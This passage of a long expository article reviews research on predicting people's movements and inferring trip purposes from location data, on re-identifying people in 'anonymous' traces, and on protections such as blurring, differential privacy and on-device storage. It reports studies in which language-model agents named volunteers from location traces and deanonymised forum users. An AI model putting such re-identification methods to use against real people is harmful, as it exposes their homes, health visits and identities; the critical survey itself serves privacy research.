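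Halfway through a trip, a version of Krumm and Horvitz's method that used only earlier destinations had a median error of about 5 km, compared with 3 km for the full method. The error fell to 2 km when they also gave the model the driver's destinations from later in the survey. The 2 km figure is the best known, but it describes a system that already has data on nearly everywhere the driver goes. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement from 5 km to 3 km came from using the route, because the full method also allowed for new places. An error of 3 km is small enough for choosing which traffic warnings to show a driver, but too large for telling which building the driver is heading for.

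### What "93% predictable" means

Song and colleagues studied how well any algorithm, including one not yet invented, could predict which phone mast a person would be near in the next hour. They measured the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. Someone moving at random among a typical user's places would have an entropy of 6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 64 equally likely places. Given the order and timing of past visits, the typical person's actual entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than two places.

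A result called Fano's inequality converts entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. For a person with entropy S who moves among N places, the ceiling Π solves

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess will be right, and the rest is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 0.93. Most people in the data had a ceiling close to this, whether they usually stayed within 10 km or regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres.

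So 93% is an upper limit on accuracy, not an accuracy that anyone achieved. It applies to people who used their phones at least once every two hours on average, and to mast areas of about 3 square kilometres. The headline of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) omits all these conditions.

The more serious problem is that the ceiling depends on the time step and the size of the areas. Shorter steps and larger areas raise it, because people are nearly always where they were a minute ago, and nearly always in the same county. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) demonstrated the effect with phone data from 604 students in Copenhagen. With steps of an hour and squares 1.7 km across, close to Song and colleagues' scale, the ceiling was 95.5%, but guessing that the student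 had not moved was already right 88.3% of the time.

Ikanovic and Mollgaard then removed the time spent staying put and tried to predict which different place a student would go to next. The ceiling on accuracy fell to about 71%. A simple rule, guessing the place that had most often followed the current one, was right about 40% of the time. Even 71% may be too high for everyday life, because their method counted somewhere as a place only if the student had spent at least an hour there in total during the study, which would have excluded many one-off errands.

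This criticism also applies to newer work. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes GPS data in which smaller map squares lowered the upper limit on predictability, though it stayed around 90% even when the squares were roughly the size of a building. The review treats this as evidence that human movement is intrinsically predictable. But a person at a desk for four hours is easy to predict at any spatial resolution, so the result mostly reflects how long people stay in one place. The review acknowledges that most such studies neglect visits to new places. In data on more than 400 people, *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2018) found that new places and places visited only once were key limits on accuracy.

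### Language models and the next stop

Much recent work predicts check-ins, the visits that people choose to log in an app such as Foursquare. Scores on these data are far below 93%. *TrajGEOS* (2024) reports top-1 accuracies of 27.2% in New York, 24.9% in Tokyo and 13.2% in Dallas, each at most about one percentage point above the best rival model. Check-ins omit most of a person's day, which makes the next one hard to predict, but they also exclude the long hours at home that inflate other scores.

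Large language models can attempt the same task when given the person's past stops as text. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Mobility Analytics with Semantic Location Tokenization* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), language models not trained on movement data did slightly worse than several conventional models. A model fine-tuned on movement data beat nearly all the conventional ones, and the paper's own fine-tuned system did better still on most measures.

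In their March 2026 survey, Gao and Wu found that researchers rarely use a language model alone to make predictions. In one design, the language model first predicts the kind of place, such as a restaurant, and then picks a particular one. In another, it labels past stops with likely purposes, and a conventional model uses the labels. Language models add knowledge of what places are for, which helps when a predictor is used in a new city. They are less reliable with distances, and turning coordinates into text can discard the geometry. Gao and Wu also warn that studies use different measures and that results can change with the prompt or the model version, so the systems are hard to rank.

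In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They had a week of phone location records from March 2024 for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, linked to each person's age band, gender, occupation and income level. For 1,000 of these people, they gave GPT-5.5 the record up to 14:00 on the Monday and a list of 100 places: the person's true next stop and the 99 places nearest to where the person was. The model ranked all 100, so a random ranking would put the true stop first 1% of the time.

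Given only that day's stops, GPT-5.5 ranked the true place first in 5.6% of cases. One earlier day of history raised this to 7.1%, two days to 10.7% and six days to 18.5%. Adding the four personal attributes changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on the amount of history, and none of the changes was statistically detectable. The attributes didn't help even when the current location was the only movement data the model had, although accuracy was then so low (2.6% without them) that a small benefit would be hard to see.

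GPT-5.5 did use the attributes. Adding them changed its first choice in 28% of cases, and giving it another person's attributes lowered accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0% in a subset of 800 people. But the correct attributes did not detectably improve its accuracy. They did not detectably improve the accuracy of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 either, though those tests included only 300 people and cannot rule out a gain of three or four percentage points.

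The reverse inference, from movements to income, worked better. A classifier used 18 summary features of people's movements to estimate whether their income was above the median. Given one person above the median and one below, it would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gender, age group and white-collar work, the figure was only 55% to 56%. So although income adds little to a forecast of someone's next stop, anyone who holds the movement data can still estimate income when the dataset omits it.

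### Routine stops and first visits

A simple habit rule beat GPT-5.5 in the Shenzhen test. The rule ranked places by how often the person had been there, then by how recently, and was right 33.0% of the time. The table separates return visits from first visits, and its last column is for a conventional model that Wang and colleagues trained on the test's own data. The rule's 60% on return visits is calculated from its overall score, since it cannot get a first visit right.

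| True next stop | Habit rule | GPT-5.5 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 33.0% | 18.5% | 34.8% |
| Visited before (553) | about 60% | 33.1% | 51.7% |
| First visit (447) | 0% | 0.4% | 13.9% |
| First visit, and not the farthest place on the list (142) | 0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than chance on first visits. A visit counts as first if it is the first in one week of records, so a trip to a dentist the person has seen for years can qualify. A longer history would show that some of these visits are routine. A newer language model might also make better use of the history, since the habit rule shows that GPT-5.5 missed useful information in it. Neither would help much with a place the person has never visited.

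The trained model's 13.9%, an apparent exception, comes mostly from how the researchers built the list. Because the 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person, the true stop was usually the farthest of the 100. Always choosing the farthest place was right in 61.6% of all 1,979 cases, more often than any of the models. When the true stop was not the farthest, the trained model's accuracy on first visits fell to 2.3%.

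Wang and colleagues then replaced the nearby wrong answers with popular places from all over the city. On the same 300 people, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 21.7% to 64.3%, overtaking the habit rule, which rose from 32.0% to 43.8%. Most of the wrong answers were now many kilometres away, so always choosing the nearest place would have been right 65.2% of the time across the full set. Giving the model the distance to each place raised its accuracy with the popular list but lowered it with the nearby one. A published accuracy therefore means little unless you know what the wrong answers were. Predictions outside a benchmark also have to be made without a list of 100 places that is certain to contain the right one.

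### Neighbourhoods and the people left out of averages

Planners often need a forecast for an area rather than a person. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 8,756 small census areas around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The models were given each area's income, racial composition, age structure, density, transit access and similar facts. They then predicted whether its residents ranked low, middle or high on eight measures of movement, such as how far apart their usual places were. The researchers checked the predictions against 2021 location data from nearly a million devices.

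Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The best language model for each city and measure averaged 43.5%, compared with 58.0% for the best conventional model. The comparison favours the conventional models because they had learned from areas with known answers, while the language models had no examples. On the variety of routes that residents took, the best language models scored 34.2%, barely above chance.

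Abrar and colleagues also examined whether each fact about an area raised or lowered the predictions, mainly using Gemma-3-27B, the most accurate of the language models overall. A larger Black population lowered Gemma's predictions of movement in 25 of 28 combinations of city and measure, and had no clear effect in the other three. A larger Asian population share usually raised them, although the device data linked it to less movement in 27 of the 28. The model seems to have applied one fixed assumption about each group across cities and quite different measures. That would be a poor basis for deciding where to run buses, even if overall accuracy were higher.

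The audit tested predictions about areas, so it does not show that language models make the same errors about individuals. Wang and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier work by Wu and Wang (2024), which found that adding a person's race and gender to a prompt changed the predicted destinations and exaggerated the differences between groups compared with real behaviour.

A model can also have good average accuracy but work poorly for one group. A model that is right 50% of the time for nine people in ten and 20% of the time for the tenth still averages 47%. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between age or gender groups in how predictable people could be, but this finding is about the upper limit on accuracy, not the accuracy of any working system. Wang and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Solomon and others in which accuracy did differ across demographic groups.

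Tests of these models leave some people out. Three quarters of the Predestination drivers were men, and the volunteers included Microsoft staff and their families. In Shenzhen, only 666,390 of about 4.2 million devices met the conditions for inclusion. Wang and colleagues required at least six well-recorded days out of seven and excluded food couriers and taxi drivers, whose routes depend heavily on dispatching software. These filters are sensible for a clean experiment, but they favour people with steady routines and phones that are always on. Predictions for someone with irregular shifts or a shared phone may be much less accurate than the published figures.

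### Inferring why someone stopped

In transport research, a trip's purpose is the activity at its destination, such as work, shopping or a meal. The best available ground truth is the traveller's own account, usually from a travel diary. Diaries are expensive to collect, people make mistakes when filling them in, and a model trained on diaries from one city may not work in another.

*A Two-Stage Trip Inference Model of Purposes and Socio-Economic Attributes* (2025) lists the accuracies that earlier studies reported. A set of hand-written rules from 2008 identified the purpose of just over 60% of trips. In 2010, a statistical model with four purposes was right for 67% of trips connected with home and 78% of other trips. A neural network reached 97% in 2016 with six purposes, and another reached 94% in 2021. The studies used different data and different categories, so these figures don't measure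 steady progress.

The averages also depend on how many of the stops are easy to classify. The six purposes in the 2016 study included returning home and going to work or school, which a model can often recognise from the time of day and repeated visits. If 70% of stops are at home or work, for example, a model that gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the less routine stops still has an overall accuracy of about 87%.

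Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trip Purpose Inference from GPS Trajectories via POI Semantic Zones*, analysed more than 81 million stops in Los Angeles, a scale at which collecting diaries is not feasible. For routine stops, their method identifies a person's home and workplace or school by scoring each place visited on at least two days by the hours spent there, the number of days visited and the kind of neighbourhood. For occasional stops, it scores how well each possible purpose fits the surrounding businesses, the time of arrival and the length of stay, then multiplies the three scores.

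The invented office worker stopped at a hospital campus at 12:50 and was back at work by 13:35. Suppose the surroundings give a medical visit a weight of 0.6, a meal 0.2 and a social visit 0.2. Suppose also that the probability of arriving around one o'clock is 0.08 for medical visits, 0.25 for meals and 0.06 for social visits, and that the probability of staying about half an hour is 0.3 for medical visits, 0.4 for meals and 0.15 for social visits.

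| | Medical | Meal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Arrival time | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Length of stay | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.0144 | 0.0200 | 0.0018 |
| **Share of total** | **40%** | **55%** | **5%** |

The most likely purpose is a meal. If the weights for the surroundings were 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 instead, a medical visit would be more likely, by 51% to 45%. A café missing from the map or a GPS error of a few dozen metres could change the weights that much.

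Such errors concentrate in places with many uses. A common shortcut assigns each stop to the nearest business on the map. Wang and colleagues did this in Shenzhen and found a match within 50 metres for 91% of stops, but a match does not show that the person went into that business. A clinic above a noodle shop, for example, has the same coordinates as the shop. Yang and colleagues instead group neighbouring businesses into zones and add up the activities that each business suggests. This makes the method less sensitive to one misplaced or missing business, but it cannot show which of the zone's businesses a person visited.

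Yang and colleagues had no labels for individual stops, so they compared their totals with a national household travel survey. Their method reduced the mismatch with the survey, relative to a similar earlier method, by 23% for how common each activity was, 48% for when activities began and 12% for how long they lasted. This is good evidence that the totals, which transport planners need, are more realistic, but weak evidence about any one person. If two people arrive at a shopping centre at noon and stay for an hour, one to eat and one to buy shoes, swapping their labels leaves every total unchanged. The method also gives each label a confidence score, but it calculates the score from the same assumptions as the label, so a score of 55% for the hospital lunch would not mean that 55% of such labels are correct.

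Yang and colleagues note that household surveys tend to under-report shift workers' commutes and irregular travel. Their method adds a similar bias, because it ignores weekends when looking for a workplace and allows each person only one place of work or study. It would have to label a weekend-only job or a second job as something else, such as shopping.

### Activities and motives

Some researchers use language models to infer intentions as well as activities. Gao and Wu describe a system that labels stops with intentions such as working, errands or leisure, and predicts the next place more accurately with these labels than without them. But a label can improve predictions even if it is wrong. For example, if the system simply labels short stops on the way home as "errands", the label will help it predict that home comes next, even when the person wasn't running an errand.

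Another system in Gao and Wu's survey infers a person's occupation and activities from a trace and writes a description of the day, but they list no quantitative evaluation for it. Abrar and colleagues describe a benchmark of 5,800 questions about movement records. Language models retrieved facts well but had trouble with more complex questions about meaning.

A model that labels every trip purpose correctly could still miss people's motives. Suppose the office worker did eat lunch at the hospital, and chose its cafeteria because her mother was a patient upstairs. Any benchmark would rightly count "meal" as correct, but the label leaves out why she went there. Travel diaries also contain only what people are willing to write down. Someone who visited a shop to plan a burglary would probably put "shopping", and a model trained on that diary would learn to predict the same label.

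## Attaching names to traces, and protections against it

Companies and researchers usually remove names before they share mobility traces. Someone can re-identify a trace, meaning attach a name to it again, only if it differs from everyone else's and some outside record connects it to a name. Researchers have tried to re-identify people far less often than they have measured how distinctive traces are, and writers sometimes quote a result about distinctiveness as if it were about re-identification.

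### How few points single out a trace

Uniqueness is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out by a given number of known places and times. To measure it, researchers draw a few points at random from one person's trace and check whether any other trace contains all of them. They repeat this for many people and count how often no other trace does.

Thousands of people pass through each of the places in the earlier example, but each additional time and place leaves fewer phones that match. Of the 400 phones on the hospital campus at one o'clock, perhaps five had been at the office park at 08:20, and only one of those, the office worker's, had been on her street at 07:40.

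In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues measured how unique people's movements were in the phone records of 1.5 million people. Four random points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of them, and making the places and times less precise lowered that share only slowly. Some critics thought the dataset was too small to generalize from, because in a whole country someone else is more likely to share a person's four points. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million.

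Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on three months of phone-mast records from a million people. Each point gave a person's location to about a square kilometre and the time to the hour. Two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. The size of the dataset made only a small difference, with three points singling out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000. From the two-point result for 200,000 people, El Emam's method predicted 30% for a million, but the researchers measured about 70%.

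The researchers had no records for 60 million people, so they used a model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of that size. The model uses the hours at which people use their phones, how they divide their time among favourite places, how many records each person leaves and where the phone masts stand. When the researchers varied these inputs for a dataset of 20 million, the four-point result averaged 88% but fell as low as 43%. They also proved that uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the current fall in a straight line gives a minimum. For 60 million people, the minimum is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The objection about size therefore looks wrong, though the exact figure for a country is still an estimate.

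Re-identification risk also varies between populations. In phone data from Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports a risk of nearly 75% when four points are known, levelling off at about 80% as more are added.

All these figures describe the risk from someone who already knows the person. A former partner who remembers four places where a woman was, and when, could pick her trace out of a file and read the rest of her movements. The figures don't measure how easily a stranger could find out whose trace a nameless one is. The article *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* confuses these two risks when it describes the 2013 result as a way to "de-identify users with an accuracy of 95%", since De Montjoye and colleagues counted distinctive traces and did not name anyone.

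### Homes and workplaces

A stranger rarely knows four random points from someone's trace. But most traces show where a person spends the night and the working day, and a stranger can look for a matching name in other records that list people by home address or employer.

Golle and Partridge's *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009) used US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers lived and worked in 2004 to count how many workers shared each pair of home and work areas. When both places were known to the census block, often a single city block, the median worker shared the pair with nobody. When both were known to the census tract, an area roughly the size of a ZIP code, the median group was 21 people. When both were known only to the county, the median group was 34,980.

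A typical tract was home to about 1,500 workers, so a person is fairly hard to identify from their home tract alone. But workers from the same tract commute in many directions. When the work tract is also known, 24% of all workers are in a group of five or fewer who share the same pair of tracts, and about 5% are the only person with their pair. People who live in one area and work in another are the easiest to identify, and at tract level they make up 94% of workers.

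The Census Bureau had replaced the real records with synthetic ones that preserve the overall pattern of commuting. Golle and Partridge got nearly identical results from three separate versions of the synthetic data, but synthetic records are least trustworthy for a single block, so the tract and county figures are safer to rely on. Someone who works at home has no separate workplace that could help identify them.

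Golle and Partridge say that a unique pair of places may not reveal a person's name, because there may be no directory that lists both places. They still count every unique pair as a loss of privacy, because a dataset's publisher cannot know what other records a buyer has.

### Two attempts to name people

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tested this on 172 drivers from the Microsoft survey that also supplied the Predestination trips. A program estimated where each driver lived from at least two weeks of GPS data, then looked up that location in a free online directory. The most accurate method for locating homes came within 61 metres half the time. The best methods identified nine of the 172 drivers by name.

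The directory was a large part of the problem. Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses and found only 33% listed under the right name, so a method that located every home correctly would have led to the right name for about 57 drivers.

Nineteen years later, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, used language-model agents for the same task. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland let the researchers use their home and work addresses. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone positions around those addresses, adding invented leisure stops and the kinds of gaps and errors they had seen in a real broker's dataset. The agents had to name each volunteer from the trace and public web pages, without human help, deception or access to the answers. The researchers also checked by hand and found that 25 of the volunteers could be named from public information.

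| | Krumm | Thees and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 172 drivers, United States | 43 volunteers, Switzerland |
| Traces | real, from cars | simulated around real addresses |
| Correctly named | 9 (5%) | 18 (42%) |
| Possible to name | about 57 | 25 |
| Named, of those possible | about 16% | 72% |
| Wrong names | not reported | 1 |

Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or a little over $5 per correct name, and the agents completed all 43 in a day. Under European law, whether a trace is anonymous depends on whether identification is reasonably likely with the means available, so a falling price can also affect a trace's legal status.

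Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but this exaggerates the change because Krumm's denominator includes drivers whom the directory did not list. It is fairer to compare 42% with 5%, or 72% with about 16%. Even these comparisons do not isolate the agents' contribution, because the web had grown enormously in the meantime and Switzerland has its own public records. The simulated positions also clustered around the correct address, whereas some of Krumm's drivers may have parked down the street. Real phone data could be noisier than the simulation. It could also be more revealing, because the volunteers' leisure stops were invented and could not help the agents.

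With only 25 people who could be named, the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from roughly 52% to 86%. The volunteers were a convenience sample, and those with more information about them online were easier to name. The researchers ran each case once, so they did not measure how often a second run would give a different answer. They also had no human investigators try the same cases, so the saving over human work is plausible but unmeasured.

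The agents did not name seven people who could have been named. They found the right household, and so the surname, for two of them. For another two, they found the right name but judged the evidence too weak to give it. Less cautious agents would have named more people and probably made more mistakes.

The agents may be less precise elsewhere than in this sample, where 18 of the 19 names they gave were correct. The wrong name was for one of the 18 volunteers whom public information could not single out. Suppose the agents wrongly name one in 18 such people everywhere, and only a tenth of the people in a broker's dataset can be named. Among 1,000 traces, the agents would name 72 people correctly and 50 wrongly, so about two names in five would be wrong. This calculation is only an illustration, because one error is too few to give a reliable rate.

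Agents can also identify people from text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, the agents named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 a profile. The researchers warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, since people who publish such a link are not trying to hide.

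People have also been identified from location data outside experiments. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a senior priest who resigned after a group matched his phone data with location data from the dating app Grindr and outed him as gay.

### Removing names and blurring places

Removing names leaves the trace unchanged, so the data remain almost as useful. It stops a casual reader from identifying people, but it failed to do even that when the publisher did it badly. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how outsiders recovered the taxi identifiers in data released from New York, and could then follow celebrities whom photographers had captured getting into a cab with its number visible. The company that collected the data keeps the names, or at least the advertising IDs,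 so it can still infer as much as before.

Blurring location data makes a home harder to find. Krumm altered the data in several ways and counted how many of 172 home addresses a program could still identify. With unaltered data, the best method identified 22. Rounding every position to a grid with 5 km spacing reduced this to zero, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 km reduced it to at most one. Deleting all the points near the home also worked, but the deleted circle needed a radius of 2 km.

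These amounts of blurring are probably too small for today. They defeated a program that found only 13% of addresses without blurring, and a better program might work despite more of it. Hiding a person's home also doesn't hide their workplace or a visit to a clinic across town. Golle and Partridge's results suggest that concealing both home and work takes areas the size of a county. Google's limit on the coordinates it sends to advertising bidders, about a kilometre, is closer to the size of a census tract. At that scale, the median worker shares both their home tract and their work tract with 20 others.

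How much usefulness the data lose depends on what they are for. A traffic service can do without the last few hundred metres of each trip, because it mostly needs speeds on busier roads. Positions that are off by 5 km are of little use to it, because they don't show which road a car was on. Another option is to record positions less often. Krumm cites work by Hoh and colleagues in which recording a position every four minutes instead of every minute cut the share of drivers for whom a plausible home location could be found from 85% to 40%, though Hoh's team did not know the true addresses.

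If the phone blurs a trace before sending it, the company gets only the blurred version. Blurring the trace later, before the company sells it, limits what the buyer learns but not what the company knows.

### Publishing only counts

Transport planners can often work from a table that counts the phones near each mast in each ten-minute period and contains no individual records. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* that individual movements can still be recovered from such a table.

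Suppose the counts at ten o'clock show one phone at a northern mast and one at a southern mast. Ten minutes later they show one phone slightly further north and one slightly further south. Almost certainly, each phone moved a short way rather than swapping places with the other. Xu and colleagues' program matches everyone's positions this way at once, choosing the most plausible set of links overall. It links positions on the assumption that people stay put at night and, by day, keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. It then joins one day's paths to the next day's by looking for similar routines.

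The researchers turned the records of 100,000 phone customers and 15,500 users of an app into counts, ran a program to recover individual traces from the counts, and compared the results with the original records. The program put people in the right place 73% to 91% of the time. The recovered traces had no names attached, but they were distinctive enough for someone to try to identify the people behind them. Among the phone customers, 67% could be singled out by the three places they visited most, and more than 95% by their top five.

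Nobody could check these numbers, because the data were private and the paper left out much of the detail. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues rebuilt the program for *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) and ran it on public data, with groups of 37 to 43 people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto. The original method got at most 41% of positions right. Their improved version reached 54% for the people and 32% for the taxis. They concluded that the leak is real but that the earlier figures exaggerated how accurate the method would be in practice.

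Their own test was not typical, though, because they had to shift traces in time to make them overlap and fill long gaps by repeating the last known position, and because taxis do not keep commuters' hours. The app users in the 2017 study were atypical in the other direction. They made 76% of their records at a single mast, so a program could do well by assuming that people rarely move, as in the predictability studies. Both teams also paired each recovered trace with a similar real one and then scored it against that trace, which inflates the scores. The method also requires a complete table that covers exactly the same people at every step, but many publishers leave out small counts.

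An outsider can also try to find out whether a particular person is included in a table of counts. This is revealing if the table covers the patients of one clinic, though harmless if it covers all the phones in a country. Guan and colleagues' method needs the published counts and some of the person's past visits, but no one else's traces. It generates artificial traces modelled on the counts, adds them up into many artificial tables, half of which include the target, and trains a classifier to distinguish the tables that include the target from those that don't.

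In tests on tables of 1,000 people, the classifier would rank a table that included the target above one that didn't about 99% of the time. Larger tables should protect people better, since each person changes them less. But like blurring traces before a sale, this doesn't limit what the company that made the table can do, because it already had the traces.

### Differential privacy

A publisher can add random noise to each count, and differential privacy is a way of saying how much is enough. It requires that adding or removing one record should hardly change the chance of any published result:

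P(result | data with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result | data without the record)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. With an ε of 0.66, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of 1.93. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the record is in the data can become at most 66% sure.

For a 2019 study, Google gave Bassolas and colleagues trip counts from 300 million Google Maps users, protected by differential privacy. They wrote that the data would improve an attacker's certainty by about 16% at most. In *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022) pointed out that this guarantee covered a single trip, and most people make many. In their simulations, an attacker's certainty that a person was in the data reached 70.5% if the person made three different trips in a week. One of the three researchers found that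 he had made 32 different trips in one week, which would give an attacker 95.4% certainty.

The attacker in these simulations knows everyone's trips except the target's, which Houssiau and colleagues accept is probably unrealistic when the data go only to trusted researchers. Learning that someone is among 300 million Google Maps users also reveals little about them. The guarantee for one trip still held, so a single journey to the hospital stayed well hidden.

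A weekly journey is less safe. *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) explains that privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If the same person goes to the hospital in four successive weeks, the total ε for those journeys is 2.64, and the limit on an attacker's certainty rises from 66% to 93%. Guan and colleagues found the same weakness in tests where the noise protected one visit at a time, with an ε of 1. Their classifier still ranked the two tables correctly more than 90% of the time, and 84% of the time when it had only a tenth of the target's visits.

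They recommend protecting everything a person does in a day, or a person's whole record. This requires adding more noise to the counts. In the Google data, the noise on each count was typically about 1.5 people, which hardly matters because the publisher dropped every count below 100. Houssiau and colleagues assume that nobody makes more than 70 different trips a week. Protecting all 70 at the original ε would require 70 times as much noise, or about 106 people per count. That would be an error of around 1% for a flow of 10,000 commuters, but it would make the count for a flow of 150 useless.

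Some studies need only very coarse data. *Quantifying the heterogeneous impact of lockdown policies on different socioeconomic classes* used Google's weekly flows between cells of 3 to 6 square kilometres to study Colombia's first COVID-19 wave. Counts like these don't show where a particular person is going, but the company that adds noise to them still has everyone's original trips and can predict from those as accurately as before.

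### Noise that depends on distance

Someone who wants to find a nearby restaurant has to send a position of some kind, so counts are no use. Geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés and colleagues proposed in 2013, adapts differential privacy to this case. The phone reports a random position near the true one, chosen so that for any two places x and y

P(report | person at x) ≤ e^(ε × distance from x to y) × P(report | person at y)

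Nearby places therefore produce nearly the same reports, while distant places may produce very different ones. The usual method is to pick a random direction and distance from the true location, with distant points exponentially less likely. The average displacement is 2/ε.

If a phone's settings allow a factor of 2 for every 200 metres, the average displacement is about 580 metres. If the office worker is equally likely to be at the hospital or at a café 200 metres away, one report can make an observer at most 67% sure that she is at the hospital. The limit rises to 80% for a café 400 metres away, where the factor is 4, and to 97% for one a kilometre away, where the factor is 32. The observer can tell which part of town she is in, as the restaurant search requires, but not which building.

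The restaurant list will be somewhat wrong, though searching a wider area can partly correct it. Turn-by-turn directions would not work at all. A bigger problem is that if the phone draws new noise each time it reports from her home, the errors average out. With the same settings, the average of 100 reports would lie within about 60 metres of the house half the time, which is as close as Krumm's program came with ordinary GPS data. The phone can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reporting the same false position whenever she is at home. That conceals her address, but the combination of her false home and false workplace may still be unique to her.

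Because the phone adds the noise before sending the report, this does protect her from the company that receives it, unless the company's other software on the phone also sends her true position.

### Keeping the trace on the phone

Another protection is to store location data on the device, as Google began doing for Location History in 2025. A company that keeps no central store of this data cannot search it in response to a geofence query or lose it in a breach. Much of the data's usefulness remains, since a phone can learn its owner's routine and warn of traffic without sending the history anywhere. An owner who loses the phone may also lose the history unless it is backed up, and anyone with the key to the backup can read it.

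Counts are less accurate when each phone adds its own noise than when a company adds noise to the total. Suppose a planner wants to know how many of 10,000 phones are in a district. If a company collects the true answers and adds noise with an ε of 1, its total will typically be off by one or two phones. If people don't trust the company, each phone can give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time. Each phone has the same ε of 1, and the planner can correct for the known rate of false answers, but the total will typically be off by about 96. An error of that size is tolerable for a busy district but makes the count useless for a village.

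Storing location history on the phone can protect against inference by the company that wrote the software, but only if the conclusions stay on the phone as well. A program could work out that the owner visits a hospital every Tuesday and upload "regular hospital visits" without sending any coordinates. On-device storage also does not affect what phone networks, plate readers and advertising SDKs record. Anyone who has the phone and its passcode, such as a controlling partner, can read the whole history.

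### Routes that conceal a destination

A traveller who knows that inverse planning assumes efficient travel can also choose a route that suggests the wrong goal. Masters and Sardina studied how to plan such routes in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017).

Suppose the hospital is 12 minutes from the office park, the stadium is 10 minutes from it, and the hospital and stadium are 6 minutes apart. A driver who wants to hide a trip to the hospital goes to the stadium first. When the driver arrives, the detour is zero for the stadium and four minutes for the hospital. With equal priors and a β of 0.5, the detour formula gives the hospital a probability of only 12%. The driver then turns towards the hospital. Two minutes later the two goals are equally likely, and after that the hospital is more likely.

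So the deception lasts until four minutes before the end. For a decoy like this, that figure is the direct time to the real goal plus the time between the two goals, minus the direct time to the decoy, all divided by two: (12 + 6 − 10) / 2 = 4. A decoy close to the real goal hides it for longer. Wandering on the way to the decoy doesn't change the figure, because the time already spent cancels out.

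The detour adds four minutes to a 12-minute trip and protects only against someone who is trying to predict the destination while the car is still moving. A navigation company or carmaker that records the whole journey can see that the car stopped at the hospital, whatever route it took. An observer who checks for wasted driving may also notice that the trip makes little sense for any ordinary goal. If the driver goes past the stadium every week, a recogniser like GRAIL, which learns from past trips, will come to treat the stadium road as this driver's usual way to the hospital.

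## Advertising: field experiments, data audits and enforcement records

A company that knows where phones have stopped can sell that information without predicting where anyone will go next. Advertisers mostly want a list of phones whose owners are more likely than other people to buy something.

### From a visit to an audience category

The FTC's *InMarket Media LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes how InMarket, a Texas company, made these lists. InMarket collected phones' locations through an SDK in two of its own apps and more than 300 apps from other developers. It compared each phone's location history with a map of places that interest advertisers, then sorted the phones into audience categories such as "coffee lover" and "pet owner". An advertiser could pay InMarket to show an ad to one category inside those apps, or buy the category and bid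 to show ads on the same phones through advertising auctions.

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc., and Venntel, Inc.* describes how Gravy, a Virginia data broker, sorted people by the places they visited. Employees traced the walls of each venue on a map, and Gravy's software recorded which advertising IDs appeared inside. The category "New Parents/Expecting" contained people who attended birthing classes, breastfeeding classes and support groups for new parents. "Likely Republican Voter" was based on attendance at Republican events and at venues associated with conservatism. Phones seen at toy shops and children's events could be labelled "Stay-at-Home Parents". Gravy offered more than 1,100 categories and claimed to have attached at least one to over 250 million advertising IDs.

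Each label is an inferred purpose, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the guess about the hospital lunch. The advertiser then adds another guess, for example that expectant parents will soon buy a pram. A "commuter" label needs little guesswork, because a phone that is in one district at night and another during working hours belongs to a commuter almost by definition. An "expectant parent" label is much less certain, because a midwife who teaches a weekly birthing class appears in the data more reliably than any of the couples who attend. The toy-shop rule also picks up aunts and uncles buying birthday presents. Rules like these assign each place a single purpose, whereas the trip-purpose methods described earlier at least compare several.

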